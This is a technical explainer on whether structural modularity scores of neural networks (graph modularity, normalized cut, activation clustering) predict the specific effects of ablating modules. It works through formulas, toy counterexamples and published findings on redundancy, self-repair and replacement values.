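# Testing modularity scores of neural networks by ablation and removal

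## Structural scores, ablation and the question that links them

A neural network is a large collection of simple computing units. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a result. Training adjusts the weights many thousands of times, until the network does some task well, such as labelling photographs or predicting the next word of a text. Engineers do not decide which units will do which part of the work. A network is modular to the extent that its units nevertheless form groups that do different jobs and depend little on one another.

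That description treats two properties as one. *Modularity in Deep Learning* (Sun and Guyon, 2023), a survey, found no definition of modularity that every field accepts. It lists properties including autonomy, meaning that modules interact little, and functional specialization, meaning that different modules do different things. Researchers measure something close to autonomy with structural scores, which they compute from a network's weights or activity without intervening on it. They test specialization by ablation, which means disabling a module and seeing what the network can no longer do. In both cases, a module is any group of units or weights that someone proposes as one part of the network, or a set of directions in activation space, where each axis represents one unit's output.

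### Scoring a graph

To score a network's weights, researchers first turn the network into a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) made each neuron a node and gave each pair of connected neurons an edge whose strength was the absolute value of the weight between them. In convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, the nodes were channels (one filter's output across the whole image), and an edge's strength was the sum of the absolute values of the filter weights linking two channels. Taking absolute values discards the sign, so a connection that suppresses a neuron counts as much as one of the same size that excites it. A node's degree is the total strength of its edges.

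Graph modularity, or Q, comes from network science, where Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, proposed it as a measure of how well a division into communities fits a network. For a graph with E edges,

Q = Σₛ [ eₛ/E − (dₛ/2E)² ]

where the sum runs over the modules, eₛ counts the edges inside module s, and dₛ adds up the degrees of its nodes. The term eₛ/E is the share of all edges that fall inside the module. The squared term is the share one would expect there if the edges were placed at random with every node keeping its degree. Subtracting it matters because few edges between groups is too easy a target: as Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, pointed out, putting every node in one group leaves no edges between groups at all. Q gives that empty division a score of exactly zero. For a graph with weighted edges, sums of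 strengths replace the counts.

The normalized cut, or n-cut, charges each module for its outgoing connections:

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

Here W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the edges that leave module Xᵢ, and vol(Xᵢ) is the sum of its nodes' degrees. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) interprets the fraction in terms of a random walk, in which a walker steps from node to node and picks each edge with a probability proportional to its strength. In the long run, each module's fraction is the probability that the walker, if inside the module, leaves it on the next step. A low n-cut therefore means well-separated modules, whereas for Q higher values are better.

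Take two triangles joined by a single edge. The graph has seven edges, and each triangle holds three of them. Two nodes of each triangle have degree 2 and the node on the bridge has degree 3, so the degrees in a triangle add up to 7. With the triangles as modules,

Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] = 5/14 ≈ 0.36

n-cut = 1/7 + 1/7 = 2/7 ≈ 0.29

(Von Luxburg's tutorial also gives the n-cut with a factor of one half in front, which would make this 1/7. The random-walk reading gives 2/7.) Moving one bridge node to the other triangle worsens both scores, lowering Q to 6/49 (about 0.12) and raising the n-cut to 0.7.

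In *Resolution limit in community detection*, Fortunato and Barthélemy give 1 as the upper limit of Q and say that values above 0.3 to 0.4 are usually a clear sign of real modules. They also warn that Q means little until it is compared with the Q of random graphs of the same size, because chance alone can produce a high value. Without that comparison, a Q of 0.36 on a toy graph is weak evidence of modules.

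### Finding the modules

Both formulas need a division to score, and a trained network does not come with one. Trying every division is hopeless, and finding the one with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently for all large graphs. Spectral clustering solves an easier version of the problem:

1. Choose the number of modules, k.
2. Put the edge strengths into a matrix A and the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix D, and compute the normalized Laplacian, D⁻¹(D − A).
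3. Find the k eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every node, and a small eigenvalue means that strongly connected nodes get similar numbers.
4. Treat the k numbers belonging to a node as the coordinates of a point.
5. Group the points with k-means, an algorithm that alternates between assigning points to the nearest of k centres and moving the centres to the middle of their points. Each group of points is a module.

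For the two triangles with k = 2, the smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector gives every node the same value, so it cannot separate the triangles. The next eigenvalue is about 0.205. Its eigenvector, suitably scaled, gives the nodes of one triangle the values 1, 1 and 0.59 and those of the other −1, −1 and −0.59, with ±0.59 at the bridge nodes. K-means on these values separates the two triangles. This eigenvalue is also a lower bound on the n-cut of any division of the graph into two modules, and the division into the two triangles has an n-cut of 0.286.

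Von Luxburg stresses that nothing guarantees the quality of the division the algorithm returns, so the n-cut reported for a larger graph may not be the lowest possible.

Filan and colleagues ran the algorithm with k = 12 and used the resulting n-cut to measure the network's clusterability. With twelve modules, the n-cut is the sum of twelve probabilities of leaving, so it cannot exceed 12. Before training, their fully connected networks had n-cuts of 10.2 to 10.4, which means that the walker leaves a typical module on roughly 86% of steps. They counted a lower n-cut as higher absolute clusterability. A layer with a few large weights and many tiny ones can look clusterable however the weights are arranged, so they also measured relative clusterability. They made 50 copies of the network with the weights shuffled within each layer, then calculated how many standard deviations the real network's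 n-cut lay from the copies' average.

Activation-correlation clustering groups neurons by how they behave when the network runs. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) fed validation images through image classifiers and recorded each neuron's activation. For every pair of neurons, they computed the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and so detects any relationship in which one activation steadily rises or falls with the other, even if it isn't linear. They used the square of that correlation as the strength of the edge between the two neurons, so neurons that always move in opposite directions are strongly connected. They then applied spectral clustering to the graph. This graph is much denser than the one built from weights, which connects only adjacent layers, because neurons far apart in the network can correlate. One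 can compute Q or n-cut on it in the usual way, but the result depends on the images, so a different dataset can yield different modules from the same weights.

### Disabling a module

Ablating a module means disabling it, leaving everything else as it was, and measuring performance again. Hod and colleagues use the neuroscientists' word for the same operation on a brain, a lesion. In a running network a unit always outputs some number, so whoever disables it has to choose what to put in the output's place. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, set out the usual choices:

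- zero ablation replaces the activation with 0;
- mean ablation replaces it with its average over a set of inputs;
- resample ablation replaces it with the activation that the module had on another input, drawn at random.

Each of these removes whatever the module contributed about the current input, but each can also do harm of its own. Li and Janson distinguish deletion, the loss of information the module carried, from spoofing, the insertion of false information by the replacement value. Zero is a likely cause of spoofing because it can be a highly unusual value for a unit, and later units may react to it as a strong signal. *Circuit Breaking* (2023), a paper on removing model behaviours by ablation, describes the same concern.

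To see how much of a measured drop was spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that hurt performance least, which they call optimal ablation. Any damage beyond that minimum must come from the replacement. They tested this on GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI language model, using a task in which the model must finish a sentence with the correct one of two names. For the median component, the minimum damage was 11% of the damage from zero ablation, 18% of that from resampling and 33% of that from mean ablation. On that task, most of the apparent importance of a typical component therefore came from the method of removal. In convolutional image networks, by contrast, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that setting activations to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean. Neither zero nor mean ablation is a safe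 default, and drops measured with different forms of ablation are not comparable.

### The table of accuracy drops

Suppose a network performs two functions and a clustering method proposes two modules, A and B. Ablate each module in turn and note by how many percentage points the accuracy on each function falls. With invented figures:

| Ablated module | Drop on function 1 | Drop on function 2 |
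|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 48 |

A row can be condensed into a single number, the contrast, which is the target drop minus the off-target drop, divided by their sum. For module A, with function 1 as the target, this is (55 − 2)/(55 + 2) ≈ 0.93, and for module B it is 45/51 ≈ 0.88. A contrast of 0 means that both functions lost the same amount of accuracy, and 1 means that only the target lost any. The contrast doesn't show the size of the damage, since drops of 5.5 and 0.2 points also give 0.93. Another problem is that it rises above 1 when off-target accuracy improves after the ablation. The drops should always be reported with it.

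The table shows a double dissociation, in which ablating A harms function 1 and spares function 2, while ablating B does the reverse. Row A alone would not show that the two functions depend on different parts. If row B had read 50 and 4, A's contrast would still be 0.93, but function 1 would look fragile, failing whatever is removed, while function 2 survives almost anything. The reversal in row B rules out this explanation.

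Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, guard against the same confusion by comparing drops down a column. They study circuits, small sets of a language model's components that appear responsible for a task. Their specificity gap is the drop on a task after ablating its own circuit, minus the average drop on that task after ablating the circuits of other tasks. For function 1 in the table, the gap is 55 − 3 = 52 points. With the fragile version it shrinks to 55 − 50 = 5, which reveals the problem. The gap down a column is better evidence that a particular module, and not damage in general, matters to the function. Someone planning a deletion needs to know what else will break, and the contrast along a row comes closer to showing that.

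Even a large gap leaves open how much any loss of units would have cost. The remedy is a size-matched random control. Hod and colleagues compared each module with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer, and Li and Subramani built the comparison into their definition of necessity:

necessity = (accuracy after random ablation − accuracy after module ablation) / intact accuracy

If the intact network scores 90%, the network without module A scores 35%, and a network missing an equal number of random units scores 80%, the necessity of A is (80 − 35)/90, or 0.5. Using the full 55-point drop from the intact score would overstate it.

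A module is necessary for a function if the function fails without it, and sufficient if the function survives when everything else is ablated. A module can easily have one property without the other. An early layer that every computation passes through is necessary for all functions but sufficient for none. If a network has two complete copies of a function, each is sufficient but neither is necessary, so ablating only one does not impair the function. Hod and colleagues describe an ideal case that excludes both situations, in which every subtask is necessary to the overall task and is carried out by exactly one group of units that does nothing else. In the table, this ideal would appear as large drops on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

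### From score to deletion

The question is whether, across modules and networks, a better structural score goes with a more specific ablation effect. Within one network, each module has its own term in the n-cut, so one can check whether the modules that the walker seldom leaves also have the highest contrast. Across networks, one can check whether a lower n-cut or a higher Q goes with a higher average contrast. Filan (2024), in the doctoral thesis *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, makes the point that modularity must have some functional relevance to help anyone understand a network. Neither score guarantees this relevance, because both count connections and have no term for what passes along them.

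The answer matters most to someone who wants to delete one capability and keep the rest, for instance to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Sun and Guyon observe that model editing, which changes one thing a trained network has learned without damaging the rest, assumes that subtasks are separable and cannot work where they are entangled. Ablation can test for separability only on functions that someone has written a test for, and a large network has more functions than anyone has listed. A score computed from the weights needs no such tests. If it predicts specificity, it could help engineers choose which modules to try removing and give them some assurance about the functions nobody thought to check. If it does not, an engineer could trust a high score and delete a module without noticing that this breaks something else.

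A successful deletion also requires more than a large number in the table. A single entry, such as the 55 in row A, can show that a function was harmed, but the whole network may have collapsed. Showing that the harm is specific requires the rest of the table and a random control. Whether the removal lasts has to be tested in another experiment, because a function can vanish when its module is deleted and then return after brief retraining, perhaps because other units still hold most of what it needs. Someone who hands over a model's weights cannot control whether the recipient retrains it. When weights will be shared, a function therefore counts as removable only if deleting its module eliminates it, leaves the other functions intact, and keeps it from returning in a recovery test, in which the experimenter retrains the damaged network and measures how fast the function comes back.

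## What graph scores imply about function, and what they do not

If no path of non-zero weights leads from module A to an output, ablating A cannot change that output, whatever values replace A's activations. Such complete separation is rare in trained networks, where many small connections usually link the modules. When connections are weak, one can still calculate a limit on how much harm an ablation can do.

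### A limit on collateral damage

Take a network of ReLU units. Each one adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, passes the sum on if it is positive, and outputs 0 otherwise. If the sum moves by some amount, the output moves by that amount or less. Let wⱼᵢ be the weight from unit i to unit j, and let Δⱼ be the absolute change in unit j's activation after the ablation of module A. For any unit j outside A,

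Δⱼ ≤ Σᵢ |wⱼᵢ| Δᵢ

where the sum runs over the units that feed j. For a unit inside A, Δ is the gap between its activation and the replacement value, which under zero ablation is the activation itself. To find a limit for an output, apply the inequality to the output, then to every unit on the right-hand side that lies outside A, and keep going backwards. Each step brings in one more absolute weight. The process stops at units of A, where Δ is known, and at the network's inputs, where Δ is 0. What remains is

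Δ(output) ≤ Σₐ Δₐ × Σₚ |product of the weights along p|

where a runs over the units of A, and p over the paths that lead from a to the output without passing through A again.

Suppose two units in A have activations 3 and 2. They feed one unit of module B with weights 0.1 and −0.05, and that unit feeds B's output with weight 2. The limit for zero ablation is 3 × 0.1 × 2 + 2 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.8. The true change is at most 0.4 because the two contributions have opposite signs, and it is 0 if B's unit is off both before and after the ablation.

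*A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) proves a closely related theorem for a wide family of ReLU networks, including those with pooling and skip connections. When some weights are set to zero, the absolute changes in the outputs total at most the sum of the absolute path products through those weights, times the largest absolute input value (or 1, if that is larger). The theorem applies directly to zero ablation, which is equivalent to zeroing all the weights that leave a module. Because it uses the size of the input instead of the module's activations, it covers many inputs at once but is never tighter than the limit above. For every architecture in the family, the theorem's limit is exact for some network and input, so it can't be lowered without further assumptions. The theorem doesn't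 cover attention, the mechanism that language models use to move information between words.

In deep networks, though, the limit is usually far above the real damage, because it is calculated as if every path were active and every contribution had the same sign. In a network with layers of 100 units and weights of size 0.1 with random signs, a change of size d in every unit of one layer gives a limit of 100 × 0.1 × d = 10d in the next. But most contributions cancel, so the typical change is about √100 × 0.1 × d = d, or less where units are off. After five layers, the limit is 100,000 times the typical change.

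The n-cut does not reflect how the limit on an ablation's effect grows with depth. For example, a network might have two equal modules, A and B, in which the absolute weights entering each unit add up to 2 from its own module and 0.1 from the other. The random walker leaves its module on 4.8% of steps at any depth, so the n-cut is always 0.095. If ablating A changes none of A's activations by more than d, B's outputs can change by at most 0.1 × (1 + 2) × d = 0.3d with two layers of weights. With ten layers, they can change by up to 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512) × d, or about 102d. Gonon and colleagues derive the same exponential growth for fully connected networks in general. A low n-cut therefore guarantees much less in a deep network than in a shallow one.

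The limit also applies only to an off-target entry in the table of accuracy drops, the harm that ablating A does to function 2. It sets no lower limit on the harm to function 1, so A could still do nothing at all, or do part of several jobs. The limit assumes that each function has its own outputs. A language model predicts the next word through the same outputs whatever the subject, so every module that affects its predictions has a path to all of them.

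### Constructed counterexamples

The first network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, three hidden ReLU units and two outputs, with no biases and every weight equal to 1. Input x₁ feeds units a and u, and x₂ feeds unit b. Unit a feeds output y₁, while u and b both feed output y₂. Module A is {x₁, a, u, y₁} and module B is {x₂, b, y₂}, so the only edge between them runs from u to y₂. Multiplying u's input weight by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 does not change the function the network computes, because ReLU(10x) = 10 × ReLU(x) for any x.

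| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Weight between the modules | 1 | 0.1 |
| n-cut | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| Q | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| y₂ for inputs 3 and 2 | 5 | 5 |
| y₂ after zeroing A's hidden units | 2 | 2 |

The rescaled network is twelve times better separated as measured by n-cut, but ablating A does the same damage to B as before. Q worsens, because one heavy edge now dominates the total weight and unbalances the two modules. The path limit is correct in this case because the product along the path from x₁ through u to y₂ stays at 1, with weights of 1 × 1 before the rescaling and 10 × 0.1 after it. The outgoing weight of u shrinks tenfold, but its activation grows from 3 to 30, so its contribution to y₂ is unchanged.

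Gonon and colleagues pruned a ResNet-18, an image classifier, by permanently deleting some of its weights. Deleting the smallest weights worked as well as deleting those with the smallest path products when they removed between 10% and 80% of the weights. But after they applied random rescalings to the trained network, pruning by weight size removed different weights and test accuracy dropped sharply. Pruning by path product removed the same weights as before.

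Filan and colleagues knew of the problem. When they trained networks with an added penalty to lower the n-cut, they noted that it would encourage rescalings that do not make a network more modular "in any real sense". To prevent this, after each training step they rescaled every hidden neuron so that its incoming weights and bias had a Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of √2, and adjusted its outgoing weights to compensate. The same step gives the original and rescaled toy networks the same n-cut, 0.23. However, they describe it only for the networks trained with the penalty. For their other n-cuts, the one comparable correction is to fold batch normalization, a layer that rescales each channel's signal, into the weights of convolutional networks. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), notes that multiplying all weights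 by one number leaves the n-cut unchanged, but this does not cover rescaling a single neuron.

Differences in score between networks trained in different ways may partly reflect the scale of their neurons. The toy example does not prove that the published scores are wrong, because there is no reason to expect ordinary training to rescale neurons as carefully as the example does. Activation-correlation clustering avoids the scaling problem, since multiplying a neuron's activation by a positive number does not change the ranking that Spearman correlation uses.

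Even a perfect cut between modules need not separate functions. Suppose a network receives two pictures, each showing a coloured digit. Half of its units read the left picture and output its digit and colour, the other half do the same for the right picture, and no weight connects the halves. The n-cut is 0, and if the halves have equal total weight, Q is 0.5. No division into two modules can beat either value. With ten digits, ten colours and an intact network that makes no mistakes, ablating the left half reduces accuracy on the left picture to chance, 10%, and leaves accuracy on the right picture at 100%:

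| Ablated module | Drop on naming digits | Drop on naming colours |
|---|---|---|
| Left half | 45 | 45 |
| Right half | 45 | 45 |

The contrast is 0 in both rows. If the two functions were "read the left picture" and "read the right picture", the same modules would show a perfect double dissociation, with drops of 90 and 0. The weights contain no information about which pair of functions an engineer will want to separate.

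A poor score can be just as misleading. Let two signals, s₁ and s₂, vary between −5 and 5 around an average of 0, and let function 1 be to report s₁ and function 2 to report s₂. Two hidden units hold

h₁ = s₁ + s₂ + 10 and h₂ = s₁ − s₂ + 10

Consider a network that computes two functions, one that outputs the signal s₁ and one that outputs s₂, using two ReLU units, h₁ = s₁ + s₂ + 10 and h₂ = s₁ − s₂ + 10. The 10 keeps both units from going negative, so the ReLU doesn't change their values. The outputs recover the signals exactly, as (h₁ + h₂)/2 − 10 and (h₁ − h₂)/2. Mean ablation replaces h₁ with 10. For s₁ = 4 and s₂ = 2, the outputs become 1 and −1, so each is off by 3. Ablating h₂ also causes errors of equal size in both outputs, whatever the signals are. No partition of the units can separate the functions, because there are only two units and each carries both signals.

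Yet the functions can be separated perfectly along directions in activation space. Replacing the sum h₁ + h₂ with its average of 20, while keeping the difference h₁ − h₂, sets the first output to 0 and leaves the second at 2. The graph scores do not reveal this separation, since grouping s₁ and h₁ with the first output, and s₂ and h₂ with the second, gives a Q of 0 and an n-cut of 1. Correlating activations does not reveal it either. If the signals are independent and have equal variance, h₁ and h₂ have a correlation of 0 and look like two unrelated modules. Subspaces of this kind matter in practice in recurrent networks trained on many tasks.

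### High scores without clear modules

The constructed networks show that even a correct graph score may not reflect how a network functions. Network scientists have found that the scores can also be misleading about the graph itself.

Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, considered graphs in which each pair of nodes is linked with the same probability, so no modules are built in. With 200 nodes and a probability of 2%, a random division into seven groups puts about 8 links inside each group. But there are so many possible divisions that one can typically find another with about 36 links inside each. By their formula, that division has a Q of about 0.49, above the 0.3 to 0.4 that Fortunato and Barthélemy treat as a clear sign of modules. In large random graphs, the Q available by chance falls roughly as the average number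 of links per node to the power −2/3, so deleting 90% of the links would multiply it by about 4.6. A rise in Q after pruning is therefore weak evidence that pruning made a network modular.

Regular structure can raise Q even without random variation in the connections. Guimerà and colleagues calculate that a ring of 100 nodes, each linked only to its neighbours, reaches 0.8. Layered networks show the same effect to some extent. In a network with six layers of equal width and equal weights everywhere, separating the first three layers from the last three gives a Q of 4/5 − 1/2 = 0.3. The network needs both modules for everything it does, because every signal passes through both.

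Maximizing Q can also hide small modules. Merging two modules raises Q whenever the links between them outnumber d₁d₂/2E, the number expected at random from their total degrees d₁ and d₂. As the rest of the graph grows, that expected number falls below one, and merging two modules joined by a single link then raises Q. Fortunato and Barthélemy called this the resolution limit and showed that it can affect modules with fewer than about √(E/2) internal links, even when all their nodes are linked to each other. In their example, 30 groups of five fully linked nodes form a ring, with one link between neighbouring groups. Treating each group as a module gives a Q of 0.876, while merging neighbouring groups in pairs gives 0.888.

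Modularity's bias toward merging small modules is a problem for anyone hoping to delete a narrow capability. A small set of units that held the capability could be merged into a larger module, and ablating that module would damage other capabilities too. Adjusting the score does not reliably fix this. Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues, in *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach*, found a similar size threshold for merging in another score, which has an adjustable parameter but no principle for setting it. *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (2011) reports that adjustable versions of modularity (Q) tend both to merge small modules and to split large ones, and that avoiding both at once seems basically impossible. Weighted graphs, including those built from neural networks, sometimes avoid the merging problem. Good, de Montjoye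 and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, give an example in which each module spreads its outside weight thinly over all the others, so merging never raises the score.

Good and colleagues also found that a graph with many real modules has a huge number of divisions that score almost as well as the best one, a problem that tends to be worse in weighted graphs. With 20 modules of similar size, merging any two lowers Q by at most 0.005. Such mergers produce between 2¹⁹ (about 520,000) and about 5 × 10¹³ competing divisions, depending on how the modules connect. These divisions can differ in important ways. When they sampled many high-Q divisions of the network of chemical reactions in the bacterium *Treponema pallidum*, almost half of the disagreement among the divisions concerned the two largest modules.

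Two researchers could therefore report nearly the same Q for one neural network, ablate different units, and get different tables of accuracy drops. Good and colleagues expect other scores to behave similarly. They advise particular caution with methods that return a single division, such as spectral partitioning, because these hide the alternatives. They also warn against comparing Q across networks, since its maximum tends to rise with the number of nodes and modules. This affects any attempt to correlate Q with ablation specificity across networks of different sizes.

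### What shuffled weights rule out

Comparing a network with shuffled copies of itself addresses some of these objections. Filan and colleagues made such copies for their measure of relative clusterability. The copies differ from the real network only in which neurons the large weights connect. If the real network has a lower n-cut than every copy, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

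The comparison also removes the advantage of layering. Shuffling doesn't change the total weight between two adjacent layers, so a division that keeps whole layers together has the same n-cut in every copy. This may explain an odd result in their tests of the method. With 4, 7 or 10 modules, most of the pruned, fully connected networks beat all 320 of their shuffled copies, but with 2 modules none of the 40 did. Perhaps the best two-way division separates early layers from late ones, which is equally possible in the copies.

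Pruning may leave a pattern of connections that is clusterable whatever the values of the surviving weights. To test for this, Filan and colleagues also compared their pruned networks with copies in which they had shuffled only the non-zero weights. The original networks had lower n-cuts than these copies, and these copies had lower n-cuts than the fully shuffled ones, so both the pattern and the values contributed to the low n-cuts.

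Comparing a network with shuffled copies measures how surprising its division is, not how good it is. ResNet-50, a large image classifier, had an n-cut of 4.125, against an average of 4.185 for its copies. The copies varied so little that this difference is dozens of standard deviations, but the n-cut is only 1.4% lower. The 2020 version describes its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense", even though many had lower n-cuts than all their copies.

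Shuffling doesn't solve the rescaling problem either. Suppose a network has three layers of equal width and every weight is 1 or -1. The second-smallest eigenvalue of its graph is 1, so no division into two modules has an n-cut below 1. If we multiply the incoming weights of half the middle neurons by 10 and divide their outgoing weights by 10, and do the opposite to the other half, the function stays the same, but the first half now has strong ties to the first layer and the second half to the last. Grouping each half with the layer it is strongly tied to gives an n-cut of 0.02. In the shuffled copies the large and small weights mix, and if the layers are wide, the best n-cut stays close to 1. The rescaling alone would make the network look highly clusterable, both in absolute terms and relative to its shuffled copies. Normalizing each neuron's incoming weights before building the graph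 returns the best n-cut to 1.

With that normalization and enough shuffled copies, a low n-cut is good evidence that a network's weights are arranged unusually. The network that reads two coloured digits would pass this test easily, since almost every shuffled copy would connect its two halves. But ablating either half would lower accuracy by 45 points on digits and 45 on colours.

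## What an ablation test can show

Researchers judge structural scores by ablation, so any error in the ablation test carries over to their judgement of the scores. Even correctly measured results can lead to the wrong conclusion about how the network works. Ablating a module may leave a function intact even though the module performs it, because other units also perform it or make up for the loss. Ablation may also harm a function that the module does not perform, because the replacement value passes misleading information to later layers (spoofing).

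### Redundant circuits

Suppose a network holds two copies of a circuit, A and B, and that ablating either one leaves accuracy unchanged while ablating both lowers it by 60 points. Someone who ablates one copy at a time would conclude that neither is involved in the circuit's function.

The terms *necessary* and *sufficient* are too coarse to describe the role of a single unit inside copy A. *Lost in translation*, an article on causation in the brain, uses a term from philosophy, the INUS condition, for an insufficient but necessary part of a set of factors, where the set is unnecessary but sufficient. The unit achieves nothing alone, but copy A fails without it. Copy A could do the whole job, though the network can manage without it.

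The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, divides the 60 points between the copies. A module's Shapley value is the extra damage caused by removing it, averaged over every order in which the modules can be removed one after another. Whichever copy is removed first, its removal causes 0 points of damage, and removing the other then causes 60. Each copy goes first in one of the two orders, so its Shapley value is (0 + 60)/2 = 30, and the two values add up to the total damage.

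That number does not reveal how the modules work together, because two very different networks produce it as well:

| How A and B work | Drop without A | Drop without B | Drop without both | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 0 | 0 | 60 | 30 | −60 |
| Two steps of one chain | 60 | 60 | 60 | 30 | +60 |
| Independent contributions | 30 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 0 |

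The interaction between A and B is the drop from removing both, minus the extra drop from removing A after B, minus the extra drop from removing B after A. This gives 60 − 60 − 60 = −60 for the copies and 60 − 0 − 0 = +60 for the chain. To delete the function, an engineer must remove both copies in the first network but only one step in the second.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, used both measures on a network small enough to understand completely. They evolved a network of 19 neurons to play Space Invaders. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play. They then silenced neurons and cut connections, first one at a time and then in many combinations, estimating Shapley values from 1,000 random orders of removal.

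Silencing neuron 0 alone had little effect. Cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single removal, even though silencing the neuron removes that connection too. Neuron 0 selects the action "do nothing", and its connection to itself inhibits it. Without this inhibition, an input drives neuron 0 until the player freezes. Cutting that input as well keeps neuron 0 quiet, and the player recovers. The Shapley analysis ranked neuron 0 as the most important neuron and gave the input connection a large negative value, although cutting that connection alone had little effect.

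A function lost after one brain lesion can return after a second, which neuroscientists call the Sprague effect. So even a large drop in performance after an ablation does not prove that the ablated part is necessary, since the function may need it only while some other part is present.

Ablating every combination of units quickly becomes impossible as their number grows. Nineteen neurons have 524,288 subsets, and the 144 attention heads in GPT-2-small have about 2 × 10⁴³. The heads form only 10,296 pairs, so testing every pair is realistic, but it may miss some interactions. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) built a synthetic network with known redundant pairs and known pairs that work only together. Single and pairwise ablations identified the redundant pairs but did not reliably identify the cooperating ones.

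### Compensation in language models

Removing a module can also change the output of other parts of the network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. Each layer of such a model adds its output to a running total, from which the model computes a score, or logit, for every possible next word. One can therefore calculate each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's preferred word.

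After resample ablation of one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late layers that normally lowered the preferred word's logit also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer that contributed 1.0 would appear, when ablated, to have contributed about 0.3. An earlier hypothesis attributed this compensation to dropout, a training method that switches off random units and so encourages spare capacity. However, this model was trained without dropout.

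Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same compensation, which they call self-repair, for single attention heads on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so ablation improved the prediction. They attributed perhaps 30% of it to normalization, a step in which the model divides the running total by its size. Removing a head tends to shrink the total, so the division enlarges everything that remains, even if no other unit takes over the head's work.

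In some cases, though, other units do take over the function of the removed ones. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined how GPT-2-small chooses between two names to finish a sentence. Three attention heads copy the right name to the output. Removing them reduced the lead of the right name over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the individual effects added together. Removing the three heads while holding the backups at their original outputs reduced the lead by a further 0.57.

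They also prove that no measurement of single units in the intact network can always find such backups, because a perfectly dormant backup and a useless unit can have the same activation and the same effect when ablated alone. Gong and colleagues therefore measured each head's effect twice, once with the three main heads present and once with them removed, and ranked the heads by how much their effect increased. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

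Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that compensating units are dormant. They had four language models judge statements true or false, and found in each model one or two neurons responsible for more than half of the judgement. They then weakened and reversed the signal in these neurons step by step and measured how later units responded. Of the 81 later units they tested, 68 responded roughly in a straight line, whereas the contribution of a backup that switched on only after a failure would have stayed flat and then risen. Of these 68 units, 52 were counterweights, whose contribution rose as the signal weakened. Many counterweights had been opposing the correct answer in the intact model, and ablation removed that opposition.

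Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven families of language models, each layer partly cancels what the previous layer added, even without ablation. GPT-2 is one of the two exceptions, so this cancellation cannot explain the backup heads there. But Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten GPT-2-small heads they could test on the name task followed the straight line, all seven as counterweights. Their main evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer, so genuine backups may still exist elsewhere.

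The distinction matters less to an engineer trying to remove a function than to someone explaining the network. If the function survives the ablation, the engineer's deletion has failed, whatever the reason. The small drop in performance correctly measures the effect of the deletion, but it underestimates the module's part in the intact computation. Retraining may increase this underestimate. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports a preliminary experiment with one attention head in which self-repair grew steadily as the model was trained further on the name task.

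### The replacement value

The choice of replacement value can change which modules look important, as well as how important they look. On the name task, Li and Janson ranked the components of GPT-2-small by the damage that each form of ablation caused. As a reference they used counterfactual ablation, which inserts the activation from a matching sentence with different names and so disturbs little besides the information in question. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the same order:

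| Ablation | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 0.907 |

Ahmad and colleagues give a way to see what goes wrong with the simpler methods. Take a neuron that helps to distinguish true from false statements, with activation 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false twin. Let m be the midpoint, 5, and Δ the twin's activation minus the statement's own. Replacing the activation with v then delivers a dose of

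λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the distinction between the answers, and −1 gives the neuron the value for the opposite answer. Zero ablation gives a dose of 2 × 5/(−2) = −5 on the true statement and +5 on the false one. Both doses produce five times the normal signal for "false". Zeroing this neuron therefore makes it signal "false" for both statements rather than removing its information.

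Mean ablation is safer but not neutral. With an average of 5.3 over the whole dataset, the true statement receives a dose of 0.3. If the two activations had been 5.1 and 4.9, the same average would give a dose of 3, strengthening the signal the ablation was meant to remove.

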